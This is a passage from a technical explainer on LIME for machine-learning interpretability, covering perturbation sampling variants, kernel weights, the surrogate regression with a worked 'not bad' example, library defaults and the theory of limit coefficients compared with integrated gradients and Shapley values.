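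One argument for being true to the data is that nobody will ever apply with that record. Two models that agree on all real applicants make the same decisions, so it seems wrong for their explanations to differ because of outputs that affect no one. Being true to the data may also suit the purpose of the analysis. For example, a medical researcher may use a model to find out which characteristics go together with a disease. If two blood markers carry the same information and the model happens to use only one of them, an explanation that gives the other no credit describes an accident of training.

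It makes sense to break the correlations between columns when finding out which ones a model uses, but to keep them when learning about the people or things in the data. Tabular LIME, however, breaks more correlations than it needs to in order to be faithful to the model. The right-hand formula overwrites the known columns and takes all the remaining ones from the same real record, so they stay consistent with one another. LIME draws the remaining columns separately too, so a switched-off age and a switched-off employment history can contradict each other.

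Amoukou and Brunel set a minimum standard that both sides could accept: a column should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a column that does. They argue that LIME fails even this test when the columns are independent and the calculations exact. In one of their examples, the model uses columns 1 and 2 when column 6 is zero or below, and columns 3 and 4 when it is above zero. For an instance with a negative value in column 6, only columns 1 and 2 contribute to the local formula, but LIME has trouble singling them out. A likely reason is that many of the samples have a positive value in column 6 and so follow the other formula. Drawing the columns separately is already realistic here because they are independent, so more realistic sampling would not fix a problem caused by sampling too far from the instance.

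### Sampling closer to the real data

If LIME had access to the training rows, it could draw samples that resemble them. ELI5, a library with an alternative implementation of LIME, does this for data other than text using kernel density estimation. It draws each sample by picking a training row and adding a little noise. A 19-year-old with one year of employment might become a 20-year-old with a few months, but not someone with 30 years of employment.

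Knab and colleagues describe several variants that go further:

- ALIME trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and reconstructs the row from them. It draws samples from a normal distribution with the help of this network, and it also measures distance in the compressed numbers, so rows that differ in one column but are otherwise typical of the same kind of person can count as close.
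- MeLIME lets the user choose among four generators. Two are kernel density estimation and a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder designed to generate new examples. The third, principal component analysis, finds directions in which columns vary together. The fourth, word2vec, produces word embeddings in which related words lie close to each other. MeLIME also fits the surrogate in small batches of samples to make the fit more robust.
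- GMM-LIME describes the training data as a mixture of several normal distributions and samples from the mixture. This can represent distinct groups, such as students and pensioners, that a single bell curve would blur together.
- SEGAL, for time series, trains a generative model of the data and samples from that.
- DLIME sorts the training rows into clusters and takes the instance's nearest neighbours from them. Its samples are real rows, so none is impossible, but a small cluster gives the surrogate little to work with.

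CALIME draws samples using a causal graph, which records which columns influence which others. It could, for example, draw an age first and then a length of employment that fits it. The quality of the samples depends on the graph, and a missing arrow between age and employment would bring back the impossible rows.

Image methods can keep related parts together too. MPS-LIME, also in the survey, links neighbouring patches in a graph and samples groups in which every patch touches every other, which should produce fewer images made of scattered fragments. Filtering the samples takes less computation and can be used with any type of data. One variant in the survey discards samples that deviate strongly from the instance's neighbourhood.

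The evidence doesn't yet show which of these generators is best. Knab and colleagues' catalogue lists ALIME, MeLIME and GMM-LIME as addressing both stability and fidelity, SEGAL as addressing stability and locality, and DLIME as addressing stability alone. These labels describe what each method tries to fix, not how well it succeeds. When developers compare their variant with anything besides the original LIME, they often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because the code for those is public. S-LIME changes the number of samples and BayLIME changes the regression, so neither comparison helps a user choose a generator of realistic rows. Shrestha and colleagues, who didn't develop LEMON, found that it had a lower error than LIME. This result supports sampling nearby, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preserving correlations between features.

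All these methods need more than access to the model. The ordinary tabular explainer can work from summary statistics, but training an autoencoder or forming clusters requires the actual rows, which an outside auditor may not have. A generator also makes its own errors. If its training data include few 19-year-olds, the 19-year-olds it generates will be unrealistic, and the explanation will reflect those errors as well as the model's behaviour.

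Realistic samples also make the surrogate harder to fit. If age and employment are nearly always switched on or off together, the samples contain little evidence about what either does alone. When the masks of two parts have a correlation of 0.95, an ordinary least-squares fit needs about ten times as many samples to estimate each coefficient as precisely as it would with independent masks. At a correlation of 1, any number of samples can determine only the sum of the two coefficients, and how LIME splits that sum between age and employment depends on the fitting method.

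Amoukou and Brunel avoid synthetic rows with a method called R-LOCO. It trains one model on all the columns and another without a given column, and records how much worse the second predicts the outcome for each real row. After repeating this for every column, it groups the rows for which the same columns matter and gives each row its group's average. This requires the true outcomes and one extra model per column. Unlike LIME, R-LOCO measures how much a column helps to predict the outcome for the rows in a group. A column that duplicates another would score close to zero even if the original model relied on it entirely, because the retrained model could use the other column.

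## Weighting the samples and fitting the linear model

After the black-box model scores the perturbed samples, LIME weights them and fits the linear surrogate. The 2016 paper and the public library differ on most details of these two steps, so a description based on the paper may not match the software.

### The proximity weight

A sample's weight falls with its distance D from the instance:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

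The kernel width ν sets how fast a sample's weight falls with distance from the instance. The instance itself has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. A sample at distance ν has a weight of 0.61, one at 2ν has 0.14, and one at 3ν has 0.01. In the fit, two samples with the same mask and output, each with a weight of 0.5, count as much as one such sample with a weight of 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) write this function as exp(−D²/σ²). The two forms agree when ν = σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. The library's code takes the square root of their expression, so the kernel width a user enters is ν. Someone who copies σ from a paper without dividing by √2 gets a wider kernel than intended, and a sample that should have a weight of 0.25 gets 0.5.

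### Distances for text, images and tables

The 2016 paper suggests cosine distance for text and Euclidean (straight-line) distance for images. By default, the library compares masks for all three types of data. The instance's own mask is all ones, so a sample's distance depends only on m, the number of its d parts that are off.

For text and images, the library uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Between a mask and the all-ones mask it comes to

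$$D = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{d}}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. The default kernel width for images is 0.25. For text it is 25, but the code first multiplies the distances by 100, so the weights are the same.

For tables, the library uses Euclidean distance. The distance between the masks of a sample and the instance is √m, where m is the number of columns in which the two fall in different bins. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore write the default weight as exp(−‖1 − z‖²/(2ν²)), where ‖1 − z‖² equals m. The default width ν is 0.75√d, which is three quarters of the largest possible distance.

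With these defaults, the weight depends only on the share of parts that are off:

| Share of parts off | Weight, text and images | Weight, tables |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

LIME keeps explanations of text local mainly through the weights, because a sample that has lost nearly all its words gets almost no weight. The weights do much less to keep explanations local in tables, where a row that falls outside the instance's bin in every column still has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of columns. In a table with ten numeric columns, about two sampled rows match the instance in at least eight columns, and together with the instance itself they carry about 0.1% of the total weight.

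Published accounts of the tabular width disagree. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give it as 0.75d, and some papers write √(0.75d). The library's code settles the matter. The documentation of the LIME library gives the square root of the number of columns, times 0.75, and so does *lime tabular*, a copy of the code for tables. The difference matters in practice. For ten columns, this is what each formula implies:

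| Formula | Width | Weight of a row with every column off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75√d (the code) | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.75d | 7.50 | 0.91 |

Anyone who reimplements LIME with a width of 0.75d gets weights that barely distinguish near rows from far ones.

Measuring distance between masks also does not reflect how far a value has moved. The flu patient's temperature of 38.6 falls in a bin that starts at 37.8, so a sampled temperature of 37.7 lowers the weight exactly as much as one of 35.0. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg instead measure the distance between the actual values, which would distinguish these two samples. They regard it as a smoothed version of the mask distance with the same behaviour.

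### The weighted squared loss

LIME now looks for the linear formula that comes closest to the model's outputs. It minimises

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\right)^2, \qquad g(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d$$

Here x_i is the i-th perturbed sample, z_i is its mask, and π_i is its weight. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's output when every part is off, and β_j is the coefficient of part j. Because the loss squares each error, an error of 0.2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 with the same weight.

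Versions of the linear fit differ in two ways. The 2016 paper's model has no intercept, so it must output zero when every part of the input is off, while the library does fit an intercept. *Explaining the Explainer* divides the sum by the number of samples n. This changes the best coefficients only if the formula also includes a penalty, because the division makes the penalty n times stronger relative to the sum.

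### A worked example: "not" and "bad"

Suppose a review contains the words "not" and "bad", and a model gives it a positive score of 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that LIME uses each of the four possible masks once and that each missing word multiplies a sample's weight by a factor q. Euclidean distance between masks gives such weights, with q = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

| Words kept | Mask | Model's score | Weight | Weight at q = 0.5 |
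|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 11 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| not | 10 | 0.4 | q | 0.5 |
| bad | 01 | 0.1 | q | 0.5 |
| neither | 00 | 0.5 | q² | 0.25 |

The surrogate has three unknowns: the intercept and a coefficient for each word. Write e for the model's score minus the surrogate's output, with a subscript for the words kept. The loss is

$$L = e_{\text{both}}^2 + q\,e_{\text{not}}^2 + q\,e_{\text{bad}}^2 + q^2 e_{\text{none}}^2$$

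At the minimum, a small change to any of the three unknowns leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives one equation for each unknown:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intercept:} \quad & e_{\text{both}} + q\,e_{\text{not}} + q\,e_{\text{bad}} + q^2 e_{\text{none}} = 0 \\
\text{"not":} \quad & e_{\text{both}} + q\,e_{\text{not}} = 0 \\
\text{"bad":} \quad & e_{\text{both}} + q\,e_{\text{bad}} = 0
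\end{aligned}$$

The last two equations make both single-word errors equal to −e_both/q. Substituting this into the first equation gives e_none = e_both/q², so e_both determines the other three errors.

To find that number, add the errors for "both" and "none" and subtract the two others. The intercept and the coefficients cancel, which leaves only the model's scores:

$$e_{\text{both}} - e_{\text{not}} - e_{\text{bad}} + e_{\text{none}} = 0.7 - 0.4 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7$$

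Replacing the other three errors by their expressions in e_both gives

$$e_{\text{both}}\left(1 + \frac{2}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2}\right) = 0.7, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_{\text{both}} = \frac{0.7\,q^2}{(1+q)^2}$$

The coefficient of "not" is the surrogate's output for both words minus its output for "bad" alone. The coefficient of "bad" follows in the same way, and the intercept is the output for neither word:

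$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_{\text{not}} &= (0.7 - e_{\text{both}}) - (0.1 - e_{\text{bad}}) = -0.1 + \frac{0.7}{1+q} \\
\beta_{\text{bad}} &= (0.7 - e_{\text{both}}) - (0.4 - e_{\text{not}}) = -0.4 + \frac{0.7}{1+q} \\
\beta_0 &= 0.5 - e_{\text{none}} = 0.5 - \frac{0.7}{(1+q)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

At q = 0.5, "not" gets 0.37, "bad" gets 0.07 and the intercept is 0.19. The surrogate's outputs are then:

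| Words kept | Model | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The errors double with each missing word because the weights halve. Even so, the surrogate predicts 0.62 for the review it is supposed to explain, compared with the model's 0.70, and its weighted R² is only 0.56.

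No choice of coefficients could match all four scores. Adding "not" to a text with "bad" raises the score by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7, but adding it to a text without "bad" lowers the score by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. The surrogate has only one coefficient for "not", which least squares sets to a weighted average of the two effects. At q = 0.5, the weights are two thirds and one third, so the coefficient is 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.37. Adding "bad" changes the score by 0.3 when "not" is present and by −0.4 when it is absent, so its coefficient is the weighted average, 0.07. A different kernel width would change q and therefore the coefficients, even for the same model and review.

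Fitting the surrogate to the same data without an intercept, as in the 2016 formula, would change the coefficients to 0.48 for "not" and 0.18 for "bad".

### Choosing which parts to keep

An explanation may include at most K parts, and finding the best K exactly would mean trying every combination. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for a photograph. If a photograph has fifty patches, there are about ten billion ways to choose ten.

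The approximation, K-LASSO, has two stages. The first uses the Lasso, a regression that adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A strong enough penalty sets every coefficient to exactly zero, and as it weakens, parts receive non-zero coefficients a few at a time. LIME keeps weakening the penalty as long as no more than K parts have non-zero coefficients. The second stage discards the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and refits the model on the chosen parts by weighted least squares.

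With K = 1 in the example, "not" enters first and the explanation leaves out "bad". The refitted surrogate has an intercept of 0.23, a coefficient of 0.37 for "not", and an output of 0.60 for the full review. The coefficient of "not" stays the same only because the four weighted masks are perfectly balanced. In a random sample, dropping one part usually changes the coefficients of the others slightly.

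The library offers K-LASSO's selection stage as an option, but it isn't the default. According to the LIME documentation, the default rule depends on how many parts the user asks for:

- For six or fewer, the library uses forward selection. It starts with no parts, tries each one in turn and keeps the one that raises the weighted R² most. It then repeats this with the remaining parts until it has enough.
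- For seven or more, it fits all the parts once and keeps those with the largest coefficients, whether positive or negative.

Asking for seven words instead of six therefore changes the selection method as well as the length of the list. For images, the limit is 100,000 patches, so in practice the library keeps them all. Its display function then highlights up to five.

### The ridge penalty

After selecting the parts, the library fits them by ridge regression, even if the user has chosen the Lasso for the selection. It minimises

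$$L + \alpha \sum_{j} \beta_j^2$$

with α = 1 by default and no penalty on the intercept. Ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero but, unlike the Lasso, seldom makes any of them exactly zero. A user can replace it with another regression, for instance ordinary least squares.

How much the penalty matters depends on the total weight of the samples. When the weighted masks are uncorrelated, it multiplies each coefficient by

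$$\frac{S_j}{S_j + \alpha}, \qquad S_j = \sum_i \pi_i (z_{ij} - \bar{z}_j)^2$$

where z̄_j is the weighted share of samples in which part j is on. In the "not bad" example, S is 0.5 for both words, so a penalty of 1 would cut their coefficients to a third, from 0.37 and 0.07 to 0.12 and 0.02. If each mask appeared a thousand times, S would be 500 and the cut would be 0.2%.

Real explanations are usually close to the second case. With the default settings, S is roughly 500 for a text of ten words or a table of ten columns, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 0.2%. For an image with fifty patches, it shrinks them by about 0.8%. The penalty has a large effect only when the total weight is small, for example because the kernel is very narrow.

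### The library's defaults

| Setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance between masks | cosine × 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width ν | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75√d |
| Most parts in the explanation | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Selection at that setting | largest coefficients | all parts | largest coefficients |
| Ridge penalty α in the final fit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

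These values have probably not changed for some time. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed July 2024 as the date of the latest change to the library's repository.

The defaults can produce a very different explanation from the simplified calculation. Suppose the review consists of just the two words "not bad". Every sample except the unaltered text loses at least one word, so about 1,250 of the 5,000 keep only "not", 1,250 keep only "bad", and 2,500 are empty. A sample with one word has a weight of 0.50 and an empty one has 0.0003, so the total weights are:

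| Words kept | Samples | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 1 | 1 |
| not | about 1,250 | about 629 |
| bad | about 1,250 | about 629 |
| neither | about 2,500 | about 0.8 |

The surrogate then fits the two single-word texts almost perfectly, and errors on the other texts add little to the weighted loss. Solving the ridge regression with these weights gives "not" a coefficient of 0.21 and "bad" one of −0.09. "Bad" now counts against the review, whereas in the simplified calculation it counted slightly in favour. The surrogate's output for the full review is 0.31, compared with the model's 0.70, yet the weighted R² is 0.99 because the single-word texts dominate that measure too.

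Such a short text is an extreme case. With ten words, about 500 samples lose only one word and have a weight of 0.98 each, so the surrogate has plenty of data near the instance. The library also returns the surrogate's output for the instance, and comparing it with the model's output would reveal the problem in this case.

### What an explanation costs

Fitting a regression to a few thousand masks is quick. LIME usually spends most of its time running the black-box model, once for each perturbed sample. By default, it makes 5,000 model calls to explain a text or a table row and 1,000 to explain an image.

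Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. Explaining additional classes takes little extra time, because a classifier returns the probabilities of all its classes at once. The library reuses the same samples and repeats only the fit for each class. For images, it explains the five most probable classes by default.

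In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples (at most 0.6 milliseconds each) and no special optimisation. Explaining a prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. Their hardware is now a decade old, so these timings mainly show how much the running time depends on the model.

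For a current model, multiplying the time for one call by the number of samples gives a better estimate. An image classifier that needs 10 milliseconds per picture would take 10 seconds for the default 1,000 samples. A hosted language model that needs one second per text would take about 83 minutes for 5,000 samples if it handled them one at a time. At a tenth of a cent per call, the explanation would cost five dollars.

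Processing many samples at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of model evaluations. The library passes all the perturbed texts to the user's prediction function together, but it sends images in batches of ten unless the user raises the limit. Drawing fewer samples reduces the time proportionally but makes the coefficients noisier. Repeating the explanation to check for that noise also takes many model evaluations, since ten runs on one text require 50,000.

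## What the coefficients measure

LIME's coefficients usually appear in a bar chart with one bar per part. The energy-systems paper *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* presents them this way and calls them feature importances. A reader who sees a bar of 0.4 will naturally conclude that the feature added 0.4 to this prediction.

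That reading is right for only some models. To find out which, several researchers have calculated LIME's limit coefficients, the values the coefficients approach as the number of perturbed samples grows. Limit coefficients contain no sampling noise, so any oddity in them comes from the method.

### Tables: the difference between two averages

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limit coefficients for the tabular explainer in nearly the form the library runs. Their proof uses the fact that weighted least squares depends on the samples only through averages of how often each pair of parts is on together and of what the model outputs when each part is on. As the number of samples grows, these averages converge, and so do the coefficients. The proof assumes numeric columns, a bounded model output, an instance within the range of the training data, no ridge penalty and no selection of parts.

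The formula is simplest when the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally:

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid x_j \text{ in the instance's bin}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\right]\Big)$$

Here p is the number of bins per column, and both averages are over the perturbed samples. If there are four bins, and the model's average output is 10 when the feature lies in the instance's bin and 7 overall, the coefficient is 4/3 × (10 − 7) = 4.

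The factor of 4/3 arises because the coefficient is the average output with the part on minus the average output with the part off. A quarter of the rows fall in the instance's bin and average 10, so the other three quarters must average 6 to bring the overall average to 7, and the coefficient is 10 − 6 = 4. Rearranging Garreau and von Luxburg's general formula gives the same result for any kernel width, except that both averages are weighted by proximity. The weighting has little effect at the library's default width, because in a table with ten columns, each column that is off lowers a row's weight by only about 8.5%.

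Both averages cover many rows that differ from the instance in other columns too. Suppose a temperature above 37.8 raises a flu score by 8 points for smokers and has no effect for non-smokers, and half of the sampled rows are smokers. With a wide kernel, the temperature coefficient is 4. The patient from the earlier example doesn't smoke, so her high temperature added nothing to her score, but her explanation shows it adding 4 points.

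### Additive models and unused columns

The theorem also implies that the limit coefficients are additive over models, so if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This holds only if the output that LIME explains is itself the sum or average. Gradient-boosted classifiers, for example, add up their trees' scores and then convert the total into a probability, so the coefficients for the probability are generally not the sums of the trees' coefficients.

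Additivity also means that a small change to the model changes the explanation only a little. If two models never differ by more than 0.01 on any row that LIME might draw, including the unrealistic ones, each of the two averages can shift by at most 0.01, so no coefficient can change by more than 0.02.

A column that the model doesn't use has a limit coefficient of exactly zero, whatever the rest of the model does. Because LIME draws the columns independently, whether an unused column is on or off is unrelated to the values in the other columns, so the two averages are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a dataset of wines with a model that ignored the last six columns. Over 100 runs, those columns had coefficients of zero apart from sampling noise.

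The converse doesn't hold, because a column that the model uses can also get a coefficient of zero. This can happen even with a linear model, where the formula becomes

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \big(\text{mean of } x_j \text{ in the instance's bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\big)$$

and λ_j is the model's own coefficient for the column. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for every year of age, and the ages that LIME draws have these averages:

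| Age bin | Average age in the bin | Average of the other three | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 25 | 48.7 | −23.7 |
| 30 to 42 | 36 | 45.0 | −9.0 |
| 42 to 55 | 48 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| over 55 | 62 | 36.3 | 25.7 |

LIME gives age a coefficient of −9 for an applicant aged 41 and 7 for one aged 43, although the model treats every year of age alike. The coefficient compares the applicant's age bin with the other bins, so its sign does not show whether the score rises or falls with age.

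A column's coefficient is zero if the instance falls in a bin whose mean equals the average of the other bins' means. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten columns, each with training values spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance near the middle. With four bins per column, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. When they used five bins for the same model and instance, the instance fell in the central bin of every column, and all ten coefficients were close to zero. A user who saw the second explanation might conclude that the inputs don't affect the model's prediction.

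The multiplier in brackets also makes the sizes of coefficients hard to compare. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg used a slightly simplified version of LIME to explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. The model's two slopes are equally steep, but LIME gave the columns coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 because the instance lay differently within its bins in the two columns. They concluded that users should not pay too much attention to the values of the coefficients. The multiplier is still useful when columns have different units, such as years of age and dollars of income. Multiplying each slope by a typical difference in its column expresses both in units of the model's output.

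The library's binning option determines whether the coefficients are slopes or comparisons between bins. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a cautionary analysis of explanation methods in business research, proves that LIME without binning recovers a linear model's own coefficients as the number of samples grows. The ridge penalty has no effect in the limit because the library keeps it fixed as the number of samples increases. In the lending example, the coefficient for age without binning would be 1 for every applicant, which is the change in score per year of age.

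### Text: closed forms for rules and linear models

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, extended the theory to text. There, subtracting the model's average output without a word from its average output with the word would not isolate that word's effect. LIME first draws how many words to remove, so a sample that keeps one word has probably kept many others. In a long text, "food" remains in two thirds of the samples that keep "table" but in only one third of those that remove it. For a model that outputs 1 when "food" is present and 0 otherwise, the difference would be 0.33 for "table", which has no effect on the output.

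The regression corrects for this. Each word has an average output, taken over the samples that keep it. With a wide kernel and a long text, a word's coefficient is about three times the difference between its own average and the mean of the other words' averages. In the example, "food" gets 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and "table" gets roughly zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau also give closed forms for models that check whether certain words are present, which include simple decision trees. If a model outputs 1 when r particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, their formula gives each of those words a coefficient of about

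$$\frac{6}{(r+1)(r+2)}$$

with a wide kernel. That is 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. All other words get coefficients that are small but, unlike unused columns in a table, not exactly zero.

One of the paper's examples is a model that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing z for the presence of each word, the model is

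$$z_{\text{food}} + z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}} - z_{\text{food}}\,z_{\text{about}}\,z_{\text{everything}}$$

Because coefficients are additive, we can calculate the explanation term by term. "Food" gets 1 from the first term and −0.3 from the last, for a total of 0.7. "About" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the default kernel width, the same calculation gives about 0.57 for "food" and still 0.2 for the other two. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the results matched their theory, and "food" had the highest coefficient.

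This explanation picks out the right three words in a sensible order and gives all three positive coefficients. But deleting any one of them from the review would leave the output at 1. If "food" is deleted, for example, "about" and "everything" are still there. The coefficients reflect how the output varies across samples that have lost many words at once.

For linear text models, the usual reading of a coefficient as the word's contribution to the output is nearly right. These models often represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for a word that is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The model multiplies each value by the word's weight and adds up the products, so each product is that word's contribution. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME's coefficient is approximately 1.36 times this contribution. LIME overstates it because the TF-IDF values of a text are scaled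 so that their squares add up to 1. When LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words increase, and the model responds more strongly to them than it did in the original text. The factor is about the same for all words, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The derivation assumes a wide kernel, but its prediction also fitted 100 runs at the default width on a text of 29 distinct words.

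Results for neural networks are more limited. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the limit coefficients for a text classifier with one layer of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each word. Some researchers use these attention weights as explanations, but the paper shows that they can differ greatly from LIME's coefficients. In one sentiment example written like a movie review, LIME counted the word "questionable" against a positive prediction. The attention weight on "questionable" was also high, but attention weights are never negative, so it could not show whether the word counted for or against the prediction. The word "popular" had an even higher attention weight. The formulas do not cover a full transformer, which has many layers.

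### Images and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that with a wide kernel the limit coefficient of an image patch is

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid z_j=1\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\right]\right)$$

A patch's coefficient is the average output with the patch on minus the average output with it off, since each patch is on in half of the samples.

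When the model is linear in the pixels, the usual reading is exactly right. The coefficient of a patch equals the change in the model's output when the patch is restored from its replacement value. It depends on that value but not on the kernel width. In a test on a handwritten digit with black as the replacement, one patch got a coefficient of zero, although the model gave its pixels large weights, because the patch was already black.

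Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape spans r patches, each of them gets about 1/2^(r−1) with a wide kernel, regardless of how much of the shape it contains. A segmentation that moves a few pixels of the shape from one patch into a neighbouring patch therefore halves the first patch's coefficient and gives the neighbour an equal one. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided between the patches, but the total also shrinks when the shape spans more than two. Four patches get 0.125 each, a total of 0.5, even though hiding any one of them would lower the output from 1 to 0.

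The linear result led Garreau and Mardaoui to compare LIME with integrated gradients, a method for models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradient at the original image can mislead, because a network that is already very confident may hardly react to small changes. Integrated gradients avoids this by fading the replacement image x̄ gradually into the original image x and averaging the gradient along the way. For pixel u, the method calculates

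$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (x_u-\bar{x}_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\big(\bar{x}+t\,(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt$$

where t runs from 0 (the replacement image) to 1 (the original). Summing this over the pixels of a patch gives a number to compare with LIME's coefficient.

A model might multiply the brightness of two pixels, both of which have brightness 1 in the original and 0 in the replacement. Partway through the fade, both have brightness t. The gradient for each pixel is the brightness of the other, t, which averages 0.5 over the fade, so integrated gradients gives each pixel 0.5. LIME with a wide kernel also gives 0.5 if each pixel is its own patch. When the model multiplies three pixels, the gradient is t², which averages 0.33, whereas LIME gives 0.25. The two methods differ once more than two parts interact because integrated gradients brightens all the parts together, while LIME uses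 all combinations of bright and dark parts.

In experiments by Garreau and Mardaoui, the divergence grew with the complexity of the network. They explained predictions for 1,000 images from each of two datasets and compared the five patches that each method ranked highest, using the Jaccard index (shared patches divided by all distinct patches). On small CIFAR-10 images, this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with 0.05 for random choices. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five. Even where the top patches agreed, the coefficients differed considerably.

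These networks were already several years old in 2021, and the downward trend suggests that the resemblance can't be assumed for current image models, which are much larger. The resemblance also fails for models that aren't smooth. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at its thresholds, so integrated gradients gives every feature zero, while LIME still works. For a suitable neural network, integrated gradients needs much less computation than LIME, with 20 gradient calculations in these experiments against LIME's 1,000 model calls.

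### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values are the main alternative to LIME for dividing a prediction among features. The calculation starts with every feature off, switches the features on one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching it on, taken over all possible orders.

In the "not bad" example, the model's score is 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not", 0.1 with "bad" and 0.7 with both. There are two possible orders:

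| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the full review's score of 0.7 and the baseline of 0.5. Shapley values always sum to this difference because the steps in each order lead from the baseline to the full output.

LIME's coefficients in the simplified calculation equal the Shapley values, 0.25 and −0.05, when all four masks have equal weight (q = 1). But LIME's surrogate has an intercept of 0.325, so its output for the full review is 0.525, which differs from the actual score that the Shapley values account for.

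The match is a special case that depends on there being only two words. Each word can then join either an empty text or a text with the other word, and both methods average the two effects equally. With three parts, there are four situations in which a part can join the others, and the methods weight them differently:

| Other parts already on | Weight in LIME, all masks equal | Weight in the Shapley value |
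|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| only the first | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| only the second | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| both | 1/4 | 1/3 |

When LIME weights every combination of parts equally, a part's coefficient is its Banzhaf value, the average effect of turning that part on across all combinations of the others. The Shapley value also averages these effects, but it gives the same total weight to each possible number of other parts that are on, from none to all, and splits that weight equally among the combinations of that size. With ten parts, the combination in which all nine others are on has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley value and 1/512 in the Banzhaf value.

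The difference is easiest to see in a model that outputs 1 only if r parts are all on. The table compares the limit coefficients, with a wide kernel and four bins per column, to the Shapley value of each part:

| Parts required (r) | LIME, table | LIME, image | LIME, text | Shapley value | Drop if one part is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
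| 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |

The same logical rule produces quite different coefficients for different types of data because LIME samples each type differently. In tabular data, LIME's samples rarely have all the other required columns in the right bins, so even a decisive column gets a coefficient close to zero.

KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, fits the same kind of linear regression as LIME. As *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out, it is LIME with no ridge penalty and with these weights for a mask that keeps s of d parts:

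$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

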